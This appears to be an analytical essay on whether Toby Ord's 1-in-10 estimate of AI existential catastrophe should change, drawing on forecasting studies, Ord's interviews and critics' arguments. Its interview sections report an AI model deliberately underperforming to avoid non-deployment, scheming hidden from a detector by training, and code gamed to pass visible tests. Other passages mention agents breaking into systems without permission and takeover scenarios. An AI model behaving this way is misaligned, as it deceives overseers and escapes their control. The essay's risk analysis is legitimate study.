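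Evidence that AGI is coming raises the odds of catastrophe much less than it raises the odds of AGI. Raising the probability of AGI from 50% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 19, but the odds of catastrophe rise only from 1:9 to about 1:4.3, a ratio of 2.1. Even certainty that AGI is coming would raise the total to no more than 20%. Reaching 50% would require a higher probability of catastrophe given AGI.

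Ord's 2020 figures implied an even chance that his estimate would climb from 10% towards 20% as it became clearer whether AGI was coming, and an even chance that it would sink towards zero. Carlsmith illustrates this kind of change with an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downstream, and thinks that one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so in a mile. She should therefore be 80% confident that her estimate will rise to 10%, although she also expects to survive.

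Evidence about when AGI will arrive may also be evidence about how dangerous it will be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. If AGI is arriving sooner than Ord expected, his 1 in 5 chance of existential catastrophe given AGI should probably rise a little for that reason alone.

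Someone who accepts the 95% and still estimates 10% must therefore argue that the second factor has fallen from 20% to 10.5%. That takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.47, so they must believe that what has happened since 2020 is roughly twice as probable if people would keep control of such AI as if they would lose it.

### The search for decisive questions

Two studies by the institute looked for events that would settle this kind of disagreement early. In the first, the 22 people in Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups spent eight weeks proposing questions, most of which would have answers by 2030. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants read background papers, argued online and on video calls, and then forecast 33 of the most promising questions. For each, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the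 risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The researchers then calculated the risk that each person's forecasts implied if the event did not happen.

They scored each question by how much its answer would improve a participant's log score, on average, as a percentage of the improvement from learning whether the catastrophe would happen. An answer that settled whether it would happen would score 100%. The median score for each participant's best question was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

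METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question that would bring the two sides' estimates closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, one from each side, the answer would on average narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

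Several much-discussed events scored zero for the median participant on both sides, including US economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030 and AI writing published review articles and bestselling apps by itself. Many participants saw no clear link between economic growth and the danger from AI, and some pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

Some of the better questions asked what other people would think. The sceptics' best question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. If so, the sceptics' own median estimate would rise to 1%. The concerned group's median would be 6% if respected alignment researchers became less worried by 2030, and about 32% if they did not. Such questions leave open what evidence should change the estimate, because those researchers would themselves need evidence to change their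 minds.

There are reasons to expect low scores. Events before 2030 can reveal only so much about the seventy years after it. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise above 1%. Sceptics and worried people might also interpret the same event differently. If the event is an AI resisting being switched off, a worried person may picture an AI defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a case that only technically fits the wording.

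After the discussions, the concerned group's median had fallen only from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, although each side could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. The sceptics' steadiness deserves some weight as evidence, though perhaps not much, since their records were on short-range questions, and the institute's later results showed no clear link between accuracy on those questions and views of AI risk.

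The second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), searched more widely. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named reasonably likely events that would change it substantially. The researchers offered $1,000 for one of the best questions. They turned the answers into 75 questions with full resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters rated how informative these were.

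The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems running a country's administration would seriously harm people's rights by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. No other question scored above 2%. Still, among questions that would be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

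The numbers are rough because only eight people did the rating and all of them were fairly sceptical about AI risk. But thirteen of the 21 experts they were rating put the risk of extinction above 10%. McCaslin and colleagues also found signs that superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while experts cared as much about whether developers had managed to align their systems.

The imaginary warning that moved a forecaster from 10% to either 40% or 2.5% would score about 30%, nearly five times as much as the best question in *Conditional Trees*. A question scoring about 5% might concern an event with a 20% chance of happening, and move Ord's estimate to 22% if the event happened and 7% if it didn't. Both figures are within Ord's factor of 3. So if the two studies came close to finding the best questions, no single answer by 2030 is likely to move the estimate out of his range.

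### Evidence on whether people would keep control

The forecasts in the first study also show what people who think the risk is low expect to happen. An event counts against that view only if the people who hold it thought the event unlikely. The table gives the median forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected for some relevant events by 2030.

| Event | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if yes / no (concerned) | Risk if yes / no (sceptics) |
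|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations that AI models develop subgoals such as self-preservation | 65% | 14% | 21% / 21% | 0.15% / 0.10% |
| A solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
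| A six-month pause | 5% | 3% | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| An international AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% / 22% | 0.10% / 0.12% |

Each entry is a separate median, so the columns don't average out exactly. The participants were also mostly judging what an event would indicate, which can differ from what it would cause. For example, new safety laws might make AI safer and still be a sign of higher risk, if legislators passed them in response to something alarming.

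**How trained systems behave.** The strongest reassurance since the book comes from the kind of AI that developers built. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord recalls that the leading systems of 2019 were game-playing agents that knew nothing of human values, and that nobody knew how to teach them any. Language models have read something like a trillion words of human writing, including, he thinks, more academic ethics than he has. The problem now is getting AI to care about human values, rather than giving it enough information about them. This removes one of the difficulties behind the 1 in 5, as people who thought the risk was low would have hoped. The other difficulties remain, since a system with bad aims could use the same knowledge to tell people what they want to hear.

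In 2024, Ord also took some comfort from the fact that language models are not inherently agents, though he expected people to turn them into agents. Developers have since done so, which mostly removes that reason for comfort.

Odd or hostile behaviour in a chatbot is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2023 Microsoft released a version of its Bing search engine that threatened to take revenge on a journalist and to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord thinks it was imitating a character who makes threats, and Microsoft soon brought it under control. People who expected early products to be faulty and companies to fix them would have predicted this episode just as well as people who feared catastrophe.

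**Progress in alignment research.** A real solution by 2030 would lower the concerned group's estimate to 2%, the lowest figure in their column. Both groups gave this only a 5% chance, so failure to find a solution by then should hardly raise anyone's estimate. The sceptics would not change their estimate if a solution were found, which suggests that their low figure doesn't depend on solving the problem.

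Laboratory demonstrations of bad behaviour matter less than their publicity suggests. The concerned group thought it likely that several papers would show AI models developing subgoals such as staying in operation or gathering resources, but these papers would not change the median member's estimate. One member remarked that such behaviour is not very difficult to demonstrate. The papers' likelihood ratio on Ord's second factor is probably a little above 1.

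**Agents entering real systems without permission.** In 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems without authorisation. This is closer to Ord's scenario than a rude chatbot is, because his dangerous agent gains its first power by spreading through insecure computers. The likelihood ratio depends partly on how probable such break-ins would have been by now if people were going to keep control. They would have been fairly probable even then, since companies were giving capable agents tools and network access and sometimes confining them badly.

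Suppose that break-ins by 2026 were 90% probable if people would lose control and 60% probable if they would keep it. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the 1 in 5 to 27%. On the same figures, six years without a break-in should have lowered the 1 in 5 to about 6%. Anyone who counts the break-ins as bad news should also count their absence as good news. Carlsmith recalls hearing a worried person say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, and points out that evidence doesn't work that way.

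The ratio also depends on why the agents did it. If an agent mistook a real computer for part of an exercise, that is evidence of careless engineering, and a ratio of 1.1 might be enough. An agent that recognised the limits, went past them to get resources and hid what it had done would be far more surprising on a low-risk view. At a ratio of 3, the 1 in 5 would become 43%. A break-in alone falls short of a formal finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, which would have surprised the sceptics much more. They gave such a finding a 1% chance, and it would have multiplied their estimate by ten, which is close to the shift that Ord said took little evidence.

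**Pauses.** When developers hold back a model or stop some of their work, they show that they can stop and that they saw a reason to. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey disagreed about Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Some read it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while others expected such voluntary restraint to replace government action.

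A pause would ease one worry in Ord's reasoning, that commercial pressure would push the least cautious developer to go ahead. But people who think the risk is low also expect pauses. Some of the sceptics in the first study argued that AI experts underrate the guardrails society will put up. A short, voluntary pause by one company is therefore modest good news. It would be much better news if several competitors stopped together, at a real sacrifice and for long enough to fix something, because that is improbable on Ord's view.

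**Treaties and other government action.** Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the 2023 study said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Later that year, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Ord sees the improvement in governance as reducing the risk, and the race between the largest technology companies, which took off the same year, as increasing it.

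Ord already allowed for some response in his 10%, so ordinary regulation shouldn't lower it much. A treaty that let inspectors into rival countries' data centres would go beyond what most people expected and should lower it a lot. Restrictions on access are harder to interpret. In June 2026 the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The order shows that a government can act quickly on a particular model, but countries in a race also keep technology from foreigners.

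Taken together, these items don't come near the ratio of 0.47 that would hold the total at 10%. The language models' grasp of human values and the attention of governments lower the second factor, while racing, shorter timelines and the break-ins raise it. Much of the rest was predictable on either view. If the two sides roughly cancel, the 1 in 5 stands and the total is about 19%. A reader who finds the reassuring evidence stronger could reasonably end up at 12% or 15%. It is harder to see how the events could justify 1%, though someone who rejected the starting figure of 1 in 5 might get there.

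### Quiet years

The absence of a catastrophe is also evidence. If someone spreads Ord's 10% evenly over the century, 0.6 percentage points fall in the first six years. After six safe years, 9.4 points of risk remain out of 99.4 points of total probability:

9.4 / 99.4 ≈ 9.5%

Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives a parallel case from the war in Ukraine. It compares a theory that each new kind of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. After three new weapons and no strike, a person who began with even odds should give the first theory 48.5% and the second 51.5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.94, the same as for six safe years under Ord's estimate.

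Even the fall to 9.5% is too large for Ord's own view, in which there is hardly any danger until AI outperforms people. On that view, the years since 2020 resemble the hours before a car journey, an example Carlsmith also takes from Grace. The chance of having an accident today rises as the time to leave approaches and nothing cancels the trip, then falls with every safe mile.

Safe years after AGI would count for much more. Suppose AGI arrives and the 20% risk of losing control is spread evenly over the next ten years. The risk would fall to about 11% after five safe years and about 2.4% after nine. If the same 20% were spread over fifty years, five safe years would lower it only to about 18%. So a forecaster who wants to learn from the years after AGI should say beforehand how soon she thinks any loss of control would come.

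A forecaster has to allow for a catastrophe that nobody notices, because Ord dates the event to the moment when people can no longer recover control. If she gives a 20% chance of an AI takeover within ten years, and half of all takeovers would stay hidden throughout, then five years with no visible takeover would lower her estimate only to about 16%.

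## How Ord has restated the estimate since 2020

Ord does not appear to have revised the 10% in public since his book came out, though he has had several chances to. He has given reasons for both a higher and a lower figure. In 2026 he gave dates and odds for the arrival of very powerful AI, but no new odds of catastrophe.

### The 2024 talk

The fullest review is *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave in February 2024 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. He gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the book's figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far". He said that climate risk was down and nuclear risk was up, but for pandemics and AI he saw "no clear direction for the overall risk".

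The climate and nuclear rows show that a risk can change considerably without Ord revising his rounded estimate. The UN's climate panel had narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less likely. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals was close to expiring, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the money for nuclear peace work had pulled out. Ord called each of the nuclear changes a big deal, but he did not replace the 1 in 1,000 in either row.

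He also separated two ways in which a risk estimate can fall. People lowered the climate risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. The narrower warming range showed that the worst cases had been less likely all along. The difference matters for AI because the 10% already allows for ordinary new laws but not for unexpected good luck with the technology, which would count in full toward lowering the estimate.

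On AI, Ord discussed the shift to language models, the race between companies, and governance. He thought the effects of language models were mixed. Since they are not inherently agents, the scenario at the centre of his book "doesn't directly apply". A company might build a safe system that matched people's abilities without acting on its own, and use it to work out how to control agents. Governments might ban advanced agents and still benefit from other AI. Progress might also slow near the human level because the models learn by imitating human writing, whereas nothing had kept game-playing systems from passing the best players. But training takes so much computing power that once-cautious laboratories had come to depend on large companies that wanted products quickly.

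He thought the race was simply bad because he feared that the big technology companies, which understood the danger less well than the laboratories did, would push for riskier releases, resist useful regulation and make it harder to stop if a system looked too dangerous. He saw better governance as good news. In 16 months the US had restricted chip exports to China, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had publicly warned about the technology, and the US and Britain had each founded an AI safety institute.

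Ord did not quantify these changes, so his verdict is compatible with quite different estimates. For example, likelihood ratios of 0.7 for language models, 1.8 for the race and 0.8 for governance multiply to about 1 and leave the estimate at 10%. Changing the ratio for the race to 1.2 would lower the estimate to 7%, and changing it to 2.8 would raise it to 15%. In all three cases, a person could fairly call the picture mixed and say that the estimate had not changed much.

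### The interviews of 2025

In a June 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin cited Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10 and asked whether it had drifted up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord said, adding that the direction had been easier to see for many of the other risks. He called it a gift that the technology had turned out to imitate human reasoning and values, and another that it was not an agent by default. Nobody had aimed for either to improve safety. Both came with the easiest way of building capable systems, and he thought this kind of luck had affected safety more than any deliberate effort. But he was very concerned about the race between AI companies, and had seen evidence that they would cut corners to win it.

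The answer is slightly odd, because a credence is a person's own degree of belief. Ord probably hadn't added up the changes. Someone who reaches 10% by averaging over a wide range of values may well be unable to tell whether the average is now 8% or 13%.

He also described a change that could make powerful AI arrive more gradually. Companies had begun to improve results by letting a model do more computing on each task, and relied less on training ever larger models. Ord estimated that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much computing as the one before, so two more generations would take 10,000 times as much. If the same improvement had to come from extra computing on each task, every use would cost 10,000 times as much. A system that might have done human-level work for $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour at first. Wiblin found this reassuring, because a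 hostile system could not run enough copies of itself to rebel, and researchers could study it for years before it became cheap. Ord agreed, though he expected the cost to fall in time. If they are right, the second factor in his estimate, the chance of losing control once such AI exists, should be somewhat lower.

The published description of *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape*, an August 2025 podcast episode from The Trajectory, mentions how companies deploy models and the limits of current training, but does not include a revised figure.

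By November, one of the two gifts had largely gone. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Within Reason, Ord said that companies now took models trained on about ten trillion words and trained them further with reinforcement learning, the method of trial, error and reward behind the game-playing systems. This had made the models better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but also "more like agents again", which he thought was sad. Their written reasoning was often about how the examiner would grade them. A model that could see the three test cases for a program might write one that passed those three and did nothing else.

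He also discussed deception by AI models. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for such behaviour, had worked with OpenAI to read the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. In one test, the model had information that OpenAI would not deploy it if it did too well at a certain task, and it did badly on purpose. Ord also described an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model to stop scheming, the researchers' word for deceiving people in pursuit of a different goal. By the end of training, the detector no longer found any scheming, although the model was still doing it. Ord took some comfort in researchers being able to read the models' reasoning in plain English, which would have astonished him in 2020.

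The return of agency in AI systems should have raised Ord's estimate only a little, because he already expected it in 2024. The deception is more worrying evidence because it concerns whether training gives a system the aims its developers intended, and the experiment suggests that training may hide a failure to do so. Ord called the deception alarming but gave no number for it.

The host read him a line from the book that called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk", and Ord said it was "certainly less speculative now". He pointed to the statement on extinction risk that leaders of the top laboratories had signed, and added that some bright people in the field still think the danger is overblown. These remarks are about how well supported the estimate is, and give little indication of its size. If new evidence had ruled out both the lowest and the highest values in his original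 range, the average could still be 10%.

He also set out four kinds of AI catastrophe: a takeover by AI with its own goals, a takeover by people using AI, human extinction through weapons such as engineered viruses that AI helped someone make, and a gradual loss of power to AI systems that earn more than people do. He did not know which posed the most risk. He probably meant only that he could not rank them with confidence, but the remark reopens the question of what the 10% covers. If he thought the four equally likely and the 10% covered them all, AI that seizes power for itself would account for about 2.5%, a low figure for the scenario his book puts first. If the 10% covered only that scenario, the total for AI would be near 40%, less some overlap, which is far above anything Ord has published.

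### The 2026 interview

Ord gave his most precise figures in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026. They concern when "transformative AI" will arrive. He gave 2038 as his median date, about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years, and an 80% interval of roughly three to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance on either side:

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | By about |
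|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 |
| 20% | 2031 |
| 50% | 2038 |
| 90% | 2126 |

In 2020 he had reasoned from a 1 in 2 chance of powerful AI agents over the whole century, so he now expects something comparable far sooner. But he has changed what he is forecasting. In the book, the agents had to outperform people in almost every task. He now forecasts transformative AI, which must be capable of taking over the world, with science and technology moving at least twice as fast as before. He explained that AGI had become a poor thing to forecast, because existing systems could prove new mathematical results but couldn't run a café at a profit, and he could not show that somebody who already called them AGI was wrong.

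It isn't clear which of the two would come first. An AI might be able to seize power while still doing many ordinary jobs badly, and Ord thinks that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years of work experience to do senior jobs well. But AI that beats people at almost every task might be too expensive to run in large numbers, and so unable to take over. The change also affects the second factor. Some of the safe outcomes in his 2020 reasoning may have involved AI that outperformed people but couldn't overpower them, and the new definition excludes those cases. Someone who put the risk at 1 in 5 given the old kind of AI should therefore probably give a higher risk for the new kind.

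The dates help convert a risk estimate for 2120 into one for 2100. If the yearly chance of arrival stays constant after 2038, the table implies about an 84% chance of arrival by 2100 and 89% by 2120. If the danger comes with the arrival, about 94% of the risk to 2120 falls before 2100, and more than half falls before 2038. A 10% estimate for 2120 then becomes about 9.4% for 2100.

Asked whether AI that improves AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid runaway growth in ability, Ord said no, then softened this to "unlikely" but credible. He argued that AI research takes more than programming and may still need breakthroughs that AI can't supply. This matters for the risk because he had noticed about 15 years earlier that much of the danger in Yudkowsky's account came from such an explosion. Gradual improvement looks "somewhat safer" to him because people can watch the systems, inspect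 them and correct mistakes. He still listed four dangers: abilities could advance faster than safety work, a misaligned model could pass its aims to the models it helps build, society could skip the smaller accidents it would have learned from, and the leading company could get so far ahead that its rivals would race harder.

Ord has also changed his mind about one of the reasons behind his 1 in 5. In 2020 he thought people could not be relied on to hold back, mainly because the danger would probably never be obvious. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that if progress is gradual enough, the danger should become "pretty obvious". He compared this to the start of the Covid pandemic, when following the case numbers closely put him only about two weeks ahead of everyone else. He expects governments to become frightened in the same way, and thinks the US and China could then agree not to build superintelligence.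 He suggested that each country could, for instance, bring a million AI chips to Geneva and destroy them or hand them to an international body.

Ord favours a moratorium, which would last until people chose to lift it, over a pause that ends on a fixed date. His support for a moratorium is weak evidence of how high his estimate is. He argued that even a 1 in 100 risk of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, so the case for a moratorium would look much the same to him at 1% as at 30%. The 1 in 100 was a hypothetical figure, not a revised estimate.

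Unlike his 10% estimate, Ord's forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can soon be scored. He gives a 20% chance that it will arrive by July 2031, which will have a Brier score of 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it doesn't. He forecasts when such AI will exist, including the chance that people decide not to build it, and complains that forecasters who say only when it could exist will "never know that they're wrong". Judges might still struggle to apply his definition, because nobody can easily check whether an AI could take over the world before it tries to.

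### Why the number has not moved

Ord may have kept the 10% estimate because the good and bad news cancelled out, or because rounding hides a change. In his 2024 talk, he said climate and nuclear risk had moved in known directions but gave no new figures, so rounding did hide changes in those estimates. He reported no direction for AI, which suggests that the good and bad news cancelled out.

If Ord rounds to the nearest power of ten, evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of up to about 4 in favour of catastrophe, or about 3.4 against, would leave his estimate at 1 in 10. But his table also contains finer figures such as 1 in 30. On a scale of 1 in 3, 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, an entry of 1 in 10 covers only 5.8% to 18.3%.

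His 2026 dates are a harder test of the cancelling explanation. They imply an 89% chance of arrival by 2120. If he still put the risk given arrival at 1 in 5, the total would be almost 18%, just inside the finer rounding range. For the total to stay at 10%, the 1 in 5 must have fallen to about 11%. Gradual progress and his new confidence that people will see the danger coming are reasons for a fall, but the deceptive models, the race and the new definition are all reasons for a rise. So his true credence is more likely to be above 10% than below it, though still well within his factor of 3.

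Ord could settle this by stating the chance he now gives to a catastrophe if transformative AI arrives. An answer near 11% would mean that the evidence had cancelled out, while 20% would mean that his "1 in 10" was now a rounded 18%.

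## Objections to the number and the replies to them

Some of Ord's critics deny that people can sensibly put a number on an AI catastrophe at all, in which case it doesn't matter whether his "1 in 10" now stands for 10% or 18%. Others accept the exercise but think his estimate is wrong, usually far too high. A few don't dispute the size of the figure but object to what people do with it.

### Whether anyone has a basis for it

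The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against estimates like Ord's in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and they think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. There are no past AI catastrophes to count. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as substitutes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

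A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger. With physics and data from nuclear tests, they can work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin farming. No such theory covers technological progress or the behaviour of governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's skill at one kind of question need not carry over to a very different one. If somebody with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, the record wouldn't make the announcement credible. Without cases, theory or a relevant record, they say, such probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers". Ord's 1 in 5 chance of losing control fits that description better than his 1 in 2 chance of powerful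 AI, for which he had a survey.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of AI risk, though they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a minister who bans the open release of AI models must be able to explain the probability behind the ban. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), a reissue of their original essay with a new preface, they say that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They still favour forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

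The philosopher Richard Chappell answers people who simply dismiss the danger. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he writes that they must either be confident that the risk is negligible or think that people should ignore a risk that isn't, and he finds both positions unreasonable. The same reply applies to a government that avoids numbers. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and cut the chance of an AI catastrophe, p, by a tenth. Suppose also that the government would pay $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, to avoid the catastrophe. The rule is worth its cost if:

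0.1 × p × $100 trillion > $100 billion, so p > 1%

A minister who accepts the other figures but rejects the rule is acting as if p were below 1%, even if she never gives a number and only calls the danger "speculative".

Narayanan and Kapoor have a rough estimate too. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimism, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that somebody who can't estimate the risk can't be sure that restrictions would raise it.

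They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible advice where such policies exist, but it would rule out the $100 billion rule at any value of p, because the rule would bring only costs if the risk were zero. A government that followed the advice strictly would therefore be treating the risk as negligible.

Another of their readers raised a problem that the minister's sum doesn't solve. With asteroids, scientists can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such starting point, because people create the danger, and making a system do what its users want is also part of making a product that sells. To judge a rule, a government needs to know how much it would lower the risk (the "tenth" in the example). It can't get that from Ord's 10%, which already allows for how he expects people to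 respond.

The 10% is not an actuarial estimate, and Ord never asked readers to treat it as one. But a lack of evidence does not justify replacing it with zero.

### How large the error could be

Michael Aird doubted that Ord could be right to within a factor of 3, and the blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (2026) that the uncertainty is much larger. When researchers asked AI experts for the chance of human extinction within five years, the answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. A person guessing the population of Tanzania can't be that far off, because everyone knows it is between a few thousand and a few billion. But a probability can be arbitrarily small, so nothing limits the error on the low side.

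Even good data may not make an estimate of extinction risk much more reliable. titotal takes a list of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of attacks falls steadily as the death toll rises, and extends the trend to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over fifty years. But the data cover death tolls across only about three powers of ten and the extension covers another seven, so a slight downward curve in the trend could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

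One of the eight reasons applies closely to Ord's argument. Its example is an imaginary friend, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, Ed says 5%, because he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't happen. The scientific answer is about 1 in 14,000, so modesty has led Ed to an estimate 700 times too high. Ord reached his 1 in 5 by starting from a chance of losing control "somewhere between 5% and 95%", and he may have chosen the 5% out of the same kind of modesty.

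Unlike Ed, Ord gave a specific reason for worry. He argued that people control the planet because of abilities in which such machines would surpass them. The lower end of his range also matters less than it seems. Suppose he spread his belief evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the risk was equally likely. The average would be 31%. If he moved the bottom from 5% down to 0.01%, the average would fall only to 10%, because the high values contribute nearly all of it. Multiplying by his 1 in 2 chance of powerful AI gives totals of about 15% and 5%, both within a factor of 3 of his 10% estimate.

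In that wider range, half of the belief lies below 1%, so somebody who held it could say that the risk of losing control was "probably less than 1%" and also give a credence of 10%. Alex Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that people who take their order-of-magnitude uncertainty seriously should move toward the lower end of their beliefs. That is right for judging what kind of world they probably live in, but the average is the right figure for weighing a precaution. Even enormous uncertainty lowers the average only if there is some reason to doubt the top of the range.

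### The largest risk on a list

In June 2026 the same blogger published a simulation of a more specific error, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. When people make many imperfect estimates and pick the highest, they tend to pick one that is too high. Experienced auction bidders allow for this by offering less than they think the object is worth, since the winner is usually the person who overvalued it most. Ord compared many dangers and gave AI the highest estimate, so that estimate may be too high for the same reason.

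The simulation works in four steps:

1. A computer draws 100 imaginary threats and gives each a true probability of destroying humanity. The probabilities follow a power law with exponent 2, which means that threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The smallest is 1 in 10 million.
2. An imaginary researcher estimates each threat with a random error. About two times in three, the estimate is within a factor of 100 of the truth, and it is as likely to be too high as too low.
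3. The researcher picks the threat with the highest estimate.
4. The computer repeats all this thousands of times and compares the winner's estimate with its true risk.

The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the researcher estimated the top threat at 6.64% when the true figure was 0.00002%. With only 10 threats, about the number in Ord's table, the factor was around 1,000. When a commenter objected to the settings, the blogger tried milder ones (an exponent of 1.5 and errors of about a factor of 30), and the median overestimate was still a factor of more than 100.

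Among 100 random errors, the largest is typically about two and a half times the standard error. With a standard error of two orders of magnitude, the largest error is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The errors in the model are so much larger than the differences between the threats that the ranking mostly reflects the researcher's worst mistake.

The result also depends on the starting distribution, in which only one threat in a million has a true risk of 10% or more. Before looking at any evidence, the researcher should therefore be 99.99% sure that none of the 100 threats is as dangerous as Ord thinks AI is. The blogger argues for a power law because earthquakes, wars, floods and terrorist attacks each follow one, at least roughly. But each of those patterns covers a single kind of danger, such as small and large earthquakes, and the blogger admits that a power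 law may not hold across different kinds. Nobody has data on how the risk of extinction varies from AI to volcanoes to war.

The model's assumptions imply a definite correction for any estimate. If α is the exponent and σ is the standard error in orders of magnitude, then, as long as the answer stays well above the 1 in 10 million floor:

median true risk = estimate × 10^(−2.3 × (α − 1) × σ²)

The formula doesn't include the number of threats, so a researcher who corrects every estimate this way needs no further correction for having picked the largest. The table applies the same assumptions to a threat the researcher put at 10%, with true risks limited to between 1 in 10 million and 1. It also gives the average, which a credence should match.

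| Exponent | Typical error | Median true risk | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | factor of 100 (original settings) | 0.00004% | 0.003% |
| 1.5 | factor of 30 (milder settings) | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 2 | factor of 10 | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | factor of 10 | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | factor of 3 | 3% | 5% |
| 1.5 | factor of 3 | 5.5% | 9% |

On the original settings, the average true risk is about 3,000 times lower than the estimate, a much smaller correction than the one for the median. On the milder settings, it is about seven times lower. If Ord is right that his errors are about a factor of 3, the correction is at most a factor of 2.

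The blogger took the size of the errors from the spread of answers in surveys. That spread includes people who answered 1 in 100 billion, and it may be a poor measure of how far one careful estimate is from the truth. The middle half of the XPT's AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100, which suggests a typical error of about a factor of 18. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the middle half ranged from 1% to 25% for extinction or extreme disempowerment, which suggests a factor of about 11. With errors of that size, the average true risk behind an estimate of 10% would be between about 0.1% and 4.5%, depending on the exponent. The errors could be larger still if most of the experts share a mistake, because a shared mistake doesn't widen the spread.

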